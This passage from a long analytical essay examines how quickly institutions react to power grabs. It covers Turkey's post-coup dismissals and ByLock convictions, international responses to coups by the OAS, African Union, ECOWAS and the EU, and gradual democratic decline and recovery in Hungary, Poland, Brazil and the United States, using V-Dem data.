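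Even when a ByLock account was matched to the right person, it was unclear what using ByLock proved. Police arrested Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher in Kayseri, in September 2016 because his name was on a ByLock list. They did not complete a detailed report on his account until October 2020, almost two years after his conviction became final. The report listed one message sent and one received, both greetings, and some forwarded emails that mostly praised the Gülen movement or lamented its troubles.

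The intelligence agency said that almost all the messages it had decrypted concerned the movement's business, and that users could add a contact only if they already knew that person's code, which suited a secret organisation. This was a good reason to investigate the app's users, but weak grounds for convicting each of them of belonging to an armed group.

#### The "FETÖ-meter"

The armed forces scored their members with an Excel spreadsheet. Yaycı's office officially began using it on 11 September 2016 and, according to the state news agency, profiled at least 810,000 people. A score of 1 led to a thorough investigation, a score of 2 to suspension or dismissal, and a score of 3 to certain dismissal. Using or downloading ByLock was worth 4 points, enough by itself for dismissal.

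A successful career also raised the score. The table adds up the highest values for five items that have no obvious connection with Gülen.

| Item in an officer's record | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| High graduation grades | 0.2 |
| Early promotion | 0.3 |
| High ratings from superiors | 0.6 |
| A NATO post or another post abroad | 0.3 |
| Training as a general staff officer | 0.7 |
| Total | 2.1 |

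An excellent officer could therefore score high enough to be suspended or dismissed without ever having met a Gülenist. The reasoning was presumably that the movement had helped its members get ahead, but the spreadsheet gave the same points to officers who were simply good at their jobs. Officers also got up to 2 points for a relative who had used ByLock and up to 2.5 for one the government had dismissed by decree, so a mistake about one person could lead to mistakes about others in the family.

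These rules are fairly well documented, because a pro-government journalist published the scorecard in 2018 and Yaycı confirmed it was genuine. It is less clear how much the scores mattered. Turkut and Yıldız write that every dismissal from the armed forces since the coup relied on the system, which is hard to accept because the government dismissed nearly 1,700 members on 27 July, weeks before the office opened. Their main evidence is interviews with ten former naval officers, now in exile, who can describe only their own cases and not the 20,000 others.

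The spreadsheet required other officials' help but no artificial intelligence. Yaycı's office collected records from 16 ministries and 25 other public institutions, which he said was easy because they sent the data whenever he asked in writing. Turkut and Yıldız argue that no law allowed him to request the data.

### How long the review took

The main opposition party asked the Constitutional Court to annul several emergency decrees. On 12 October 2016, 89 days after the coup attempt, the court refused to examine them because the constitution barred challenges to emergency decrees. In 1991, however, it had ruled that it could at least check whether a decree really dealt with the emergency. By October 2016 two of the court's judges were in jail, which probably made the others less willing to challenge the government.

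In January 2017 the government set up an inquiry commission for dismissed officials. That June the European Court of Human Rights declined to hear a teacher's complaint about his dismissal, telling him to try the commission first. The commission issued its first decisions on 22 December 2017 and finished in early 2023.

Criminal cases took even longer to reach an independent court. Turkey's courts confirmed Yalçınkaya's conviction in October 2018, and the Constitutional Court rejected his complaint about a year later. He applied to the European Court of Human Rights in March 2020 and won in September 2023. The judges found by 11 votes to 6 that Turkey had punished him without a proper basis in law, and by 16 to 1 that his trial had been unfair (European Court of Human Rights, *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences*, 2023). Turkish courts had treated ByLock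 use as almost automatic proof of membership of an armed terrorist organisation, without establishing what he knew or intended.

In the next table, the time to removal runs from the coup attempt, and the time to review runs from the removal.

| Case | Days to removal | Days to review | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alparslan Altan, Constitutional Court judge, until the European Court's judgment in April 2019 | 1 | 1,004 | About 1,000 to 1 |
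| Officials dismissed on 1 September 2016, until the commission's first decisions | 48 | 477 | 10 to 1 |
| The same officials, until the commission's last decisions | 48 | About 2,300 | 48 to 1 |
| Yalçınkaya, from his suspension until the European Court's judgment | 7 | 2,622 | 375 to 1 |

The ratios are rough, partly because the European Court reviewed Altan's detention and Yalçınkaya's conviction rather than their dismissals. They also depend heavily on when the count begins. Counting from the National Security Council's first warning in February 2014, Yalçınkaya's removal took 877 days instead of 7, and the ratio falls from 375 to 1 to about 3 to 1. The state's work on the Gülen movement was not fast, but most of it was done before the public phase started. The people it removed could not begin to challenge their removal until it had happened.

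### What a successful challenge was worth

Of the roughly 127,000 people who applied to the inquiry commission, about 18,000 (14%) won. They waited at least 16 months, and in some cases more than six years, before they could return to public employment, though not always to their old post.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled that the detention of the judge Altan had been unlawful and awarded him €10,000, but a Turkish court had sentenced him to more than eleven years in prison the month before. In 2021 the European Court awarded €5,000 each to 427 other judges and prosecutors for unlawful detention.

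Yalçınkaya received no damages. The European Court considered that reopening his trial would be the best remedy. A court in Kayseri retried him and convicted him again in September 2024. Turkey's justice minister had already called the European judges incapable of ruling impartially on the matter, according to Daily Sabah.

The judgment should have helped many others, since about 8,500 similar applications were pending, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Türkiye* (2023). The Court has handled them in batches. It found violations for 239 applicants in July 2025. The Stockholm Center for Freedom reported another 893 cases in June 2026, and Haberler's *Yeneroğlu, AİHM'in ByLock kararlarında 947 başvurucuya ihlal tespitini değerlendirdi* (2026) covers 947 more applicants that September. According to the Stockholm Center for Freedom, the judges refused even to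 award costs in some of these rulings. Winners could ask a Turkish court to reopen their case, but in September 2026 a member of parliament was still calling for a law to allow retrials.

By July 2026, the European Court of Human Rights had ruled that Turkey violated the rights of more than 8,000 people in the crackdown, according to a count by the Justice Square foundation. The Stockholm Center for Freedom put total compensation at about €20.7 million. That averages less than €2,600 per person, far less than a teacher would lose in salary over seven years.

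Turkey has also ignored a direct order from the European Court of Human Rights to free a prisoner. Osman Kavala, a businessman and human rights defender, has been in custody since October 2017, accused in part over the coup attempt. The court ruled for him in December 2019 and found in 2022 that Turkey had failed to comply. In August 2026 it ordered his release again and declared that his conviction was to be treated as void, according to its *Türkiye must release Mr Kavala immediately* (2026). He was still in prison at the time, more than six and a half years after the first ruling.

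Because remedies after dismissal are so weak, officials probably need protection before a dismissal takes effect. A right to an individual hearing would help because the government could not hold the hearings secretly in advance. If each of the 50,875 people dismissed on 1 September 2016 had been entitled to a one-hour hearing, a hundred panels sitting eight hours a day would have needed 64 working days. The government would still have had its list, but courts, parliament and the public would have had about three months to react while most of those people kept their jobs. The right would work only if emergency decrees could not suspend it.

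## How fast international organisations act

Turkey's dismissed officials had to wait years for a judgment from abroad. International organisations can act much faster when their member governments make the decision, because the governments do not have to hear evidence or wait for national courts. After a military coup, they often suspend the country within days. But suspension only takes away a government's seat at meetings, so a quick decision does not mean a short response time.

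### The Organization of American States

The Organization of American States (OAS) adopted Resolution 1080 in June 1991. It applies to any "sudden or irregular interruption" of democratic government in a member state. The secretary general must call an immediate meeting of the Permanent Council, where each member has an ambassador, and the foreign ministers or the General Assembly must then meet within ten days. The text, OAS's *AG/RES. 1080 (XXI-O/91)* (1991), sets no deadline for action after that meeting. The ministers may take whatever decisions they think appropriate, and may do no more than issue a statement.

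Haiti was the first test of the Organization of American States' ten-day deadline for meeting after a coup. Soldiers overthrew President Jean-Bertrand Aristide on 30 September 1991. The organisation's Permanent Council summoned the foreign ministers that day, and they met on 2 October, according to a document circulated by the United Nations (1991). That was more than a week before the deadline. Aristide returned to Haiti in October 1994, three years after the coup, when American troops had landed with the Security Council's authorisation.

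The foreign ministers were almost as quick to act after Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's Congress on 5 April 1992. They met in Washington on 13 April, deplored what he had done, called for the "immediate reestablishment" of democratic order and arranged a mission to Lima, according to the excerpts in *Documents on Democracy* (1993). The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that they imposed no sanctions but kept the meeting formally open until the mission reported back, so they could consider them if Fujimori refused to yield.

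Most of the pressure was financial. In its resolution, the OAS asked its members only to "reassess" their economic aid, taking into account how quickly democracy returned, although the Los Angeles Times' *OAS Reserved as Fujimori Vows Reforms* (1992) says that it told them to cut off that aid. The United States suspended $167 million in aid. On 16 May an OAS committee in Lima threatened further measures, including a halt to World Bank loans.

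Two days later Fujimori flew to an OAS meeting in the Bahamas. He dropped a plebiscite on his plans and promised elections within five months for an assembly that would write a constitution. He had refused to allow such an assembly until then. The main terms were ready before he arrived. ILD's *Picking up after Fujimori's 1992 coup*, an account by the Peruvian institute that helped to arrange the compromise, says that foreign ministers were willing to accommodate him but wanted him to call the new assembly a "congress". The institute has an interest in stressing its own role, but the name he adopted, the Democratic Constituent Congress, is consistent with its account.

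Peruvians elected a new assembly on 22 November, 231 days after the self-coup and about five weeks later than promised. Fujimori's candidates won a clear majority. In *Democracy In Peru*, Hakim (1992) called the vote a tribute to international pressure, but concluded that it was a victory for Fujimori and not for democracy. The two largest traditional parties did not take part because they expected to lose, and Fujimori had already boasted that he would close the assembly if it displeased him.

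The OAS secured an election largely on Fujimori's terms. In April the ministers wanted his representatives to negotiate with the parties in the old Congress about restoring democratic order. By May they had taken note of his promise to elect a new Congress, and the old one never returned. The pressure did make him hold the election sooner than under his earlier timetable, which ran well into 1993. Hakim also expected the new assembly to give the opposition an official platform.

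Hakim blamed the OAS and the United States for easing pressure after a strong start. The American ambassador left Lima a month before the vote, and no successor was in place. But more than 70% of Peruvians supported Fujimori in polls at the time, and his opponents had not managed to organise any popular resistance. Longer pressure might have limited what he did next, but hardly anyone in Peru could have used it to restore the old Congress.

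#### The Democratic Charter

Fujimori's later rule exposed another weakness in Resolution 1080. According to a commentary from the University of British Columbia, he undermined democracy through the 1990s without anything like a conventional coup. The Inter-American Democratic Charter, which the OAS adopted in Lima on 11 September 2001, therefore also covers an "unconstitutional alteration" that seriously damages democracy.

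The charter has a wider scope but looser time limits. Any OAS member or the secretary general can request an immediate meeting of the Permanent Council, but there is no ten-day limit. The General Assembly can suspend a country only after diplomacy has failed, and only with the votes of two-thirds of the members. If the danger is still developing, the organisation needs the government's consent even to send a mission. This requirement suits a president who fears a coup, but makes the charter much less useful when the president is the danger.

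The OAS can act quickly under the charter when soldiers seize power. Soldiers flew President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras out of the country on 28 June 2009, and the OAS suspended Honduras six days later, though Zelaya never returned to office. By contrast, an OAS resolution criticising President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela failed in June 2017, when it won 20 votes, three short of the required two-thirds. Maduro's government had by then been stripping the elected parliament of its powers for more than a year.

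In *Why a Shield for Democracy in the Americas is Under Strain*, published in Americas Quarterly, the political scientist Thomas Legler reviews the first 25 years of the Inter-American Democratic Charter. He complains that the charter never clearly defines a serious violation, so governments can protect their ideological allies. The Organization of American States (OAS) has taken no collective action over Nayib Bukele's conduct in El Salvador. In August 2026 its Permanent Council called an urgent meeting of foreign ministers about Nicaragua, where Daniel Ortega had been president since 2007, without the support of Brazil and Mexico.

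Levitt (2006), in *A Desultory Defense of Democracy*, examined every crisis between 1991 and 2002 in which the OAS debated using either instrument. Levitt called the record uneven and found that domestic politics explained members' reactions better than the structure of the inter-American system. If so, a better rule would do more to speed up the meeting than to change what governments do there.

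### Suspension in Africa

The African Union's founding treaty bars governments from its activities if they took power unconstitutionally. Its members had already agreed in 2000 that coup leaders should get up to six months to restore constitutional order before facing further sanctions. A 2007 charter also prohibits people who carry out a coup from standing in the election held to restore that order.

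The African Union suspended members nine times between August 2020 and November 2025. The median delay was two days. The longest was nearly four weeks, for Niger in 2023, because governments disagreed about whether to threaten force. The Union did not suspend Chad after its president died in April 2021 and the army installed his son instead of the speaker of parliament, who was next in line under the constitution.

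Suspension often ends as the OAS's pressure on Peru did, after an election that keeps the person who seized power in office. The African Union suspended Gabon the day after General Brice Oligui Nguema seized power there on 30 August 2023. Although the Union bars coup leaders from standing in the elections that follow, he won the presidential election in April 2025, and the Union readmitted Gabon within weeks.

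ECOWAS, the West African bloc, can also use troops. Its record since 2016 ranges from complete success to no success. This table gives the number of days since the date in the first column.

| Case | First collective decision | Foreign troops sent to stop the seizure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gambia, 9 December 2016 | Day 8, ECOWAS promises to enforce the election result | Day 41 | Yahya Jammeh leaves on day 43 |
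| Niger, 26 July 2023 | Day 4, sanctions and a one-week ultimatum | None | Coup leaders still in power when most sanctions end on day 213 |
| Guinea-Bissau, 26 November 2025 | Day 1, ECOWAS suspends the country | None | A general takes office on day 1 |
| Benin, 7 December 2025 | Same day | Same day | The coup fails within the day |

**The Gambia.** President Jammeh at first accepted his election defeat, then rejected it on 9 December 2016. His term ended in mid-January, so ECOWAS had a clear date after which he was no longer the lawful president. His successor, Adama Barrow, took the oath in neighbouring Senegal on 19 January 2017 and asked for help. ECOWAS troops crossed the border that day, then paused to let mediators try again. Gambia's army chief had said his men would not fight, and Jammeh flew into exile on 21 January.

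**Niger.** The presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July 2023. ECOWAS closed the borders, froze assets and gave the soldiers a week to restore him. Nigeria cut off its electricity supply to Niger. The ultimatum expired on 6 August without military action. Niger is many times larger than the Gambia and has a much stronger army. Its neighbours Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an intervention as an attack on themselves, and Nigeria's Senate opposed one. ECOWAS lifted most of the sanctions in February 2024, a month after all three countries announced they were leaving the bloc. Making a threat and not carrying it out may have been worse than making none, because later plotters could see how far ECOWAS would go.

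Officers in Guinea-Bissau took power a day before the election commission was due to publish presidential election results. ECOWAS suspended the country the next day, and the African Union did so the day after that. ECOWAS already had a stabilisation force in the country, so distance does not explain why the force did not intervene. It was unclear whom the troops should have put in office, because the commission had not declared a winner and some observers, including Nigeria's former president Goodluck Jonathan, suspected that the outgoing president had staged the coup.

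Soldiers in Benin announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon, but they did not capture him, and much of the army stayed loyal. His government asked neighbouring Nigeria for aircraft and then for ground troops. Nigerian jets struck the plotters that day, France helped with surveillance, and Talon was back on television by evening. Nigeria's Senate approved the deployment two days later. ECOWAS also ordered its standby force to Benin, but Nigeria's immediate help was decisive.

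ECOWAS had more than a month to prepare in the Gambia, so speed alone cannot explain these results. Foreign troops succeeded where a recognised president was free to invite them and the country's own army would not fight for his opponents. Bazoum was a prisoner, and Guinea-Bissau had no agreed election winner. A government that wants outside help should protect its ability to ask for it by keeping the president and the legal successor in different places and maintaining a working communication link with neighbouring governments.

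### Do reactions shorten coup leaders' rule?

Larger studies suggest that foreign reactions have some effect. *The International Community's Reaction to Coups* (Shannon and colleagues, 2015) examined responses from 1950 to 2011 and found that outsiders were more likely to react if a coup overthrew a democracy, came after the Cold War, or took place in a country with close ties abroad. *Even Generals Need Friends* (Thyne and colleagues, 2018) found that, on average, governments that came to power in coups lasted longer when other states and organisations supported them, and fell sooner when they met hostility.

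Foreign hostility did not necessarily bring these juntas down, because governments may condemn a junta more readily if it already looks weak and hold back if they expect to deal with it for years. In Niger, the junta outlasted unusually harsh sanctions.

Outside pressure is most likely to lead to an election. *Coups and Democracy* (2014), by Marinov and Goemans, found that most successful coups before 1991 installed durable rulers, while most later ones led to competitive elections within five years. They link the change to Western aid, which after the Cold War came to depend on holding elections. Peru fits this pattern, though it also shows that the person who seized power may win the election.

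Rules against coups may also deter some attempts. Powell and colleagues, in *Combating Coups d'état in Africa, 1950–2014* (2016), found fewer coups in Africa after the continent's organisations adopted such rules. Their data end six years before the run of coups that began in Mali in 2020, so the effect may have been weaker or less lasting than it looked.

### The European Union and Article 7

The European Union has never had to respond to a coup in a member state. Its main procedure for protecting democracy, Article 7 of its founding treaty, has been used only against elected governments. *Rule of law in Poland*, by the human rights federation FIDH, summarises the procedure's three stages as a finding of a clear risk to the Union's values, a finding of a serious breach, and the suspension of rights such as voting in the Council, where the member governments meet.

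| Stage | Who must agree, in a union of 27 | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear risk of a serious breach | Parliament, and 21 of the other 26 governments | 6 governments |
| Serious and persistent breach | Parliament, and all 26 other governments | 1 government |
| Suspension of rights | A qualified majority of the other governments | A large minority |

None of the stages has a deadline. The European Commission, the Union's executive, started the procedure against Poland over its court reforms on 20 December 2017, about two years after the government responsible for them took office. The European Parliament started the procedure against Hungary on 12 September 2018, more than eight years after Viktor Orbán returned to power. Neither case reached the second stage, according to Niels Kirst, a legal scholar at Dublin City University. The Council held hearings but did not vote on the first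 stage in either case.

Once procedures were open against both Poland and Hungary, the second stage had almost no chance of succeeding. The procedure was designed for a single offending government, and it barred the accused government only from voting on its own case. Poland could therefore veto a finding against Hungary, and Orbán had promised to veto one against Poland.

Both cases moved only after voters had changed the government. Poland's new coalition took office in December 2023. The Commission withdrew its proposal on 29 May 2024 because it had concluded that there was no longer a clear risk, according to its *Withdrawal of the reasoned proposal under Article 7(1) TEU procedure concerning Poland* (2024). The procedure had been open for 2,352 days. Human Rights Watch objected in *European Commission Prematurely Ends Rule of Law Scrutiny of Poland* (2024) that the new government had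 not yet made all the reforms Poland needed.

The Article 7 procedure against Hungary is still open, although Orbán lost office in spring 2026. His successor, Péter Magyar, hoped to have it closed by October or November, Daily News Hungary reported. In September the Parliament was on course to end it, but a final decision was not expected until early 2027, according to Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary* (2026). The centre-right group, which includes Magyar's party, wants it closed. The Socialists are demanding further reforms first, and Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026) reports that the issue has become part of the bargaining over the Parliament's mid-term reshuffle.

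#### Money instead of votes

The Union found it easier to withhold money. A regulation in force since 2021 lets the Council freeze payments when breaches of the rule of law threaten the Union's budget. This takes a qualified majority, so a single ally of the accused government cannot block it. The Council used the regulation in December 2022 to freeze about €6.3 billion for Hungary. The Commission held back much larger sums under other rules.

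Withholding funds also has a weakness, because the accused government can bargain for their release. In December 2023 the Commission decided that Hungary's judicial reforms were good enough to release €10.2 billion. Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) notes that a summit on Ukraine was due to start the next day, and that Hungary had said it would link its decisions there to the frozen funds. The Commission maintained that the reforms met its conditions, and perhaps they did. But Orbán could block the Union's decisions on Ukraine, and the timing gave other leaders a reason to think that vetoes could win concessions.

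The funding curbs ended much faster than the Article 7 case. Hungary notified the Commission on 9 September 2026 that it had met the conditions (Law Society of Ireland, *Hungary meets EU rule-of-law parameters*, 2026). By 13 October the Council had lifted the 2022 curbs, which freed €4.2 billion and restored access to student exchanges and research grants (Euronews, *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn*, 2026). In November the Commission partially cleared a separate recovery payment of €10 billion (Euronews, *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law*, 2026).

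Freezing the funds led to some changes to Hungary's courts while Orbán was in power, which is more than Article 7 achieved, but it did not make him give up control of the state. The freeze may have helped Magyar, who promised voters he would get the funds released, though nobody can say how many votes this gained him.

### Why elected leaders get more time

International organisations usually react to military coups within days, but take years to react to gradual takeovers by elected leaders, if they react at all. This is partly because ambassadors, like protesters, recognise a coup more easily. They can agree that a president is under arrest without studying the country's constitution. It is harder to agree on the effect of a new rule for appointing judges, because it depends on many other laws, and the government's lawyers will defend each of them.

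The leaders who judge the case also have their own interests, because a coup threatens all of them, while a rule against rewriting the constitution might one day apply to them. The African Union's 2007 charter condemns constitutional amendments that prevent a democratic change of government, but the Union has not enforced this as it enforces the ban on coups, and it did not suspend Tunisia after Kais Saied shut parliament in 2021. In 2015 ECOWAS leaders considered limiting presidents to two terms, but dropped the idea after Togo and the Gambia, then under President Jammeh, objected.

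Some of the slowness is justified. An elected government can claim a mandate, and foreign governments could abuse a faster procedure against a rival whose policies they dislike. According to Americas Quarterly, the United States has already used the Democratic Charter against left-wing opponents while ignoring the conduct of friends. Requiring a broad majority protects against such abuse. Requiring unanimity goes much further, because a single ally can then protect a government from every other member.

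A deadline would have fewer drawbacks than a lower voting threshold. OAS Resolution 1080 gave ministers ten days to meet, and they met that deadline in the cases of Haiti and Peru. If Article 7 had required a vote on the first stage within six months, the Council could not have held hearings instead of voting. But its members might have voted no, and Orbán could then have told Hungarians that Europe had cleared him. Governments that doubted they had the 21 votes needed therefore had a reason to keep the procedure open without a vote.

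## Gradual takeovers and the wait for elections

In both Poland and Hungary, voters removed a government that the European Union had failed to restrain. But voters can act only on fixed dates. If a takeover began on a random day in a four-year term, they would wait two years on average for a chance to stop it. A leader can choose to start right after winning, which makes the wait nearly four years.

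Other institutions could respond during that time, but no single step seems to justify a general strike or a refusal to obey. Courts may strike down a step too late to undo its effects. In 2011 Hungary's parliament lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 judges. The country's Constitutional Court annulled the change in July 2012, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled against it that November. By then other people held many of the senior posts, and most of the judges who returned did not get their old positions.

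### Hungary, 2010 to 2026

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small ally won 53% of the list vote in April 2010, which gave them 68% of the seats, more than the two-thirds needed to change anything in the constitution. Parliament adopted a new constitution on 18 April 2011, 358 days after the second round of the election. By the end of 2011 the majority had also limited the Constitutional Court's power to review budget and tax laws, added four seats to the court, chosen every member of a new media council and rewritten the election law. Voters could not remove the majority until the next parliamentary election, in April 2014.

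| Election | Fidesz and ally, share of list vote | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 53% | 68% |
| 2014 | 45% | 67% |
| 2018 | 49% | 67% |
| 2022 | 54% | 68% |

In 2014 Orbán's alliance lost about eight percentage points of the vote but kept its two-thirds majority with 133 of 199 seats, the exact minimum. The new election law had redrawn the districts and added winning candidates' surplus votes to their party's list. The law was only part of the reason, since the opposition was divided and the old system had also favoured the largest party.

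V-Dem has classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy since 2018 (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026, *Democracy Report 2026*), meaning that several parties compete in elections but without enough freedom for the contest to be fair. Even so, voters removed Orbán on 12 April 2026 and he left office, so Hungary had not reached the point of no return after his 16 years in power. An unfair election can still remove a government if enough people vote against it and the loser leaves office.

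The winner, Péter Magyar, had been part of the Fidesz establishment until 2024. He gathered most of the opposition vote behind one party, Tisza. The electoral system favors the largest party, which was now Tisza, and the new majority was large enough to amend the constitution.

In June the new government published a constitutional amendment to remove President Tamás Sulyok, whom Orbán's majority had put in office. *Itt az alaptörvény-módosítás, mellyel Sulyok Tamást eltávolítaná a kormány* (Serdült, 2026) describes a wider plan, under which judges would decide whether the heads of the supreme court and the national judicial office keep their posts, and Constitutional Court judges would face an age limit. Parliament passed the amendment on 13 July (ABC News, *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president*, 2026). Sulyok signed it and stepped down within a week, saying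 he had no choice because he respected the letter of the law (The Irish Times, *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment*, 2026).

Magyar's method looks uncomfortably like Orbán's. *Cutremur pe scena politică din Ungaria* (Stan, 2026) says that Magyar's government used its huge majority to change the constitution and remove an office-holder it disliked, and that Magyar now wants a new constitution. *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (Jaraczewski, 2026) calls the removal of Sulyok and of Péter Polt, the Constitutional Court's president, perilous but necessary for the rule of law.

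Replacing Orbán's appointees weakens other institutions' control over the new government, at least for a while. Under the test Laebens proposed for telling a takeover from reform, this would become a takeover if the government also weakened voters' control, which a constitution written by one party could do.

### Poland's slower repair

Poland's Law and Justice party won just over half the seats in October 2015, far too few to change the constitution, but it took control of the Constitutional Tribunal by ignoring some of the rules.

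Shortly before the election, the previous parliament had elected five judges, two of them to seats that would become vacant only after the new parliament was sitting. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, refused to swear in any of the five. On 2 December the new parliament elected its own five judges, and Duda swore in four of them that night. Hours later the Tribunal ruled that three of the original five were validly elected, but those three never took their seats. The following March the government refused to publish a Tribunal ruling against it. By December 2016, about 14 months after the election, the Tribunal had a president acceptable to Law and Justice.

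Voters could have stopped the takeover in the 2019 election, but they re-elected the government. Its welfare payments were popular, and many voters presumably cared more about those than about the Tribunal.

In October 2023 the opposition parties won 248 of the 460 seats, and Donald Tusk became prime minister that December. Repairing the courts has been much harder than taking them over. Overriding a presidential veto takes three-fifths of the votes, or 276 if every member votes, 28 more than Tusk's coalition won. President Duda blocked important judicial reforms until he left office in August 2025, and his successor, Karol Nawrocki, also had the backing of Law and Justice. At the end of 2025 Poland's democracy score was still below its 2015 level, according to the *Democracy Report*.

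Law and Justice could break the rules without 276 votes, but Tusk needs that many to repair the damage lawfully. He could ignore the rules too, but then the next government would have less reason to respect his appointments. Magyar could legally remove a hostile president within a few months only because Hungary's constitution was already easy for a large majority to change.

### Brazil, 2022 to 2025

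Brazilian voters removed President Jair Bolsonaro after one term. He had spent much of it claiming without evidence that the voting machines were unreliable. On 30 October 2022 Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva beat him by 50.9% to 49.1%. The electoral court announced the result within three hours of the polls closing, and the speaker of the lower house, an ally of Bolsonaro, accepted it that night. Their speed left little time for doubts about the count to spread.

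The danger continued past the handover. According to evidence at his later trial, Bolsonaro held meetings with the military commanders where he discussed a draft decree to overturn the election result. The heads of the army and the air force refused to support it. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. Lula put the capital's police under federal control, and they cleared the buildings that evening.

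Eight months after the vote, the electoral court barred Bolsonaro from office until 2030. The Supreme Court convicted him of attempting a coup on 11 September 2025, 1,047 days after the vote, and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. As in Castillo's case, the conviction came too late to count as part of the response, but the ban had already ruled him out of the 2026 election.

Godoy and Perovano (2026), in *Brazil in the V-Dem Democracy Report 2026*, call the recovery partial and fragile. They worry about the methods that helped achieve it. The Supreme Court opened investigations into disinformation and attacks on judges without a request from prosecutors, and those powers may remain available for political use. In 1993, Guatemala's judges also acted without being asked, but they issued a short ruling against one decree, whereas Brazil's inquiries have gone on for years.

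### How fast is democracy declining in the United States?

V-Dem tries to measure such declines by asking more than 4,200 scholars and other experts to rate countries on hundreds of questions, such as whether the legislature would investigate the executive for breaking the law. It combines their answers into indices that run from 0 to 1.

V-Dem identifies declines using its index of electoral democracy, which covers elections and the freedoms of speech and association. It looks for falls of more than 0.01 in a year, and counts them as an episode once they add up to more than 0.1. Smaller changes could be noise. These thresholds mean that V-Dem detects gradual takeovers late. If a country's score fell by 0.015 a year, V-Dem would not confirm the decline until the seventh year. The 2026 report was the first to list Croatia as a declining country, and it dated the decline from 2012.

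The American decline was large enough to show up at once. The country's score on the broader liberal democracy index, which also measures checks on the executive and equality before the law, fell 24%, from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. Its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger one-year fall, five after military coups and Tunisia after its self-coup.

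The table uses figures from the *Democracy Report*. The yearly averages follow from them.

| Country | Last year before the decline | Total fall by 2025 | Average fall per year | Time taken to fall as far as the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 2009 | 0.451 | 0.028 | Over 4 years |
| Serbia | 2009 | 0.313 | 0.020 | 8 years |
| India | 2008 | 0.309 | 0.018 | About 10 years |
| United States | 2023 | 0.218 | 0.109 | 2 years, most of it in 2025 |

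These scores measure how much democracy has declined but not how hard the decline would be to reverse. Congress's control over the president fell more than any other part of the American score, from 0.86 to 0.61. Congress kept its legal powers, but its Republican majority largely stopped using them against Trump, and a new majority can start using them again without repealing anything. Hungary's score fell by a similar amount in Orbán's first four years or so, but by then he had a new constitution and many of his own appointees in place.

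#### Can the scores be trusted?

In a commentary at the back of the *Democracy Report*, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators defend the data but criticise some of the report's conclusions as overstated. They argue that the thresholds between categories such as "electoral democracy" and "electoral autocracy" are arbitrary, and that a few huge countries dominate the averages weighted by population. The scores of 175 of the 179 countries showed no statistically significant change between 2024 and 2025. The four do accept the American result, which they call the big story of the year.

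A deeper objection is that the scores rest on expert judgment. If experts everywhere read the same alarming news, they may all become more pessimistic, and averaging their answers would not remove the error. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng instead used things anyone can count, such as how often ruling parties lose elections. They found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade, though they accepted that some countries had declined. V-Dem researchers replied that they had found little evidence of experts becoming harsher over time.

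Countable indicators are flawed too, because they often register change late. Orbán won four elections in a row, but so do some governments in healthy democracies, and counting election defeats doesn't distinguish the two cases. In an IGCC working paper, Kaufman (2025) takes a position between the two sides, arguing that outright collapses of democracy are rarer than many people fear, but that counting only collapses misses a much larger number of countries where democracy has weakened and survived. Those weakened democracies matter most for judging whether institutions respond in time, because their institutions can still respond.

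### The American midterms of November 2026

V-Dem rates the quality of elections only in election years, so the American scores for 2025 still reflected the 2024 vote. In the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline “unprecedented”*, Staffan Lindberg, who led the research, called the midterms a critical test. One reason for concern was that the Justice Department had asked nearly every state for its voter lists and sued the 24 that refused. Another was that Trump had tried to use an executive order to require proof of citizenship for voter registration, though courts blocked many of its provisions.

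The midterm election took place on schedule on 3 November 2026, and the president's party lost both chambers. Democrats gained seven Senate seats to reach at least 54 of 100, and were on course for about 255 of the 435 House seats, according to Mesa's *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026). The election worked by the kind of measure that Little and Meng prefer. But a wide victory can hide interference that would have decided a close race, so the result does not prove that the election was entirely fair.

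The new Congress first meets on 3 January 2027, 713 days after Trump's inauguration. Its majority can then investigate the administration, deny it money and impeach officials. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need dozens of Republicans. Convicting an impeached president also takes two-thirds of the Senate, so they would need about 13 Republicans there. Trump has already ordered the Justice Department to investigate impeachment threats, according to CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates* (2026).

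American voters got this chance after less than two years because the constitution puts a national election in the middle of the president's term. Hungarians had to wait four years after 2010, and then voted under rules Orbán's government had written.

### How often countries recover

*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) looks for declines that countries later reversed, which the version published in 2025 calls "U-turns". To count, a substantial fall in V-Dem's electoral index must be followed by a substantial rise that starts within five years of the fall ending. The limit is meant to ensure that the recovery is a reaction to the decline. Ghana's recovery, which began in 1992, does not count as a reaction to the 1981 coup, for example, because the regime had governed for a decade with little opposition.

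The updated figures from a presentation by Nord cover 198 declines between 1900 and 2023, of which 102 (52%) became U-turns. According to the abstract of the published article, *When autocratization is reversed* (2025), the share was 73% over the last 30 years, and 90% of U-turns restored or improved on the original level of democracy.

The 52% figure is not the chance of defeating a gradual takeover, because the count includes autocracies that became harsher and then relaxed, as well as European democracies that Nazi Germany occupied and the Allies liberated. Five of the U-turns occurred in Argentina, and most of those involved military coups. Declines that begin in a democracy look more dangerous. In a policy brief for V-Dem, Nord and Lindberg (2025) report that since 1994 democracy broke down in 41 of the 49 such cases with a known outcome, and that roughly half of the countries where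 it broke down recovered soon afterwards.

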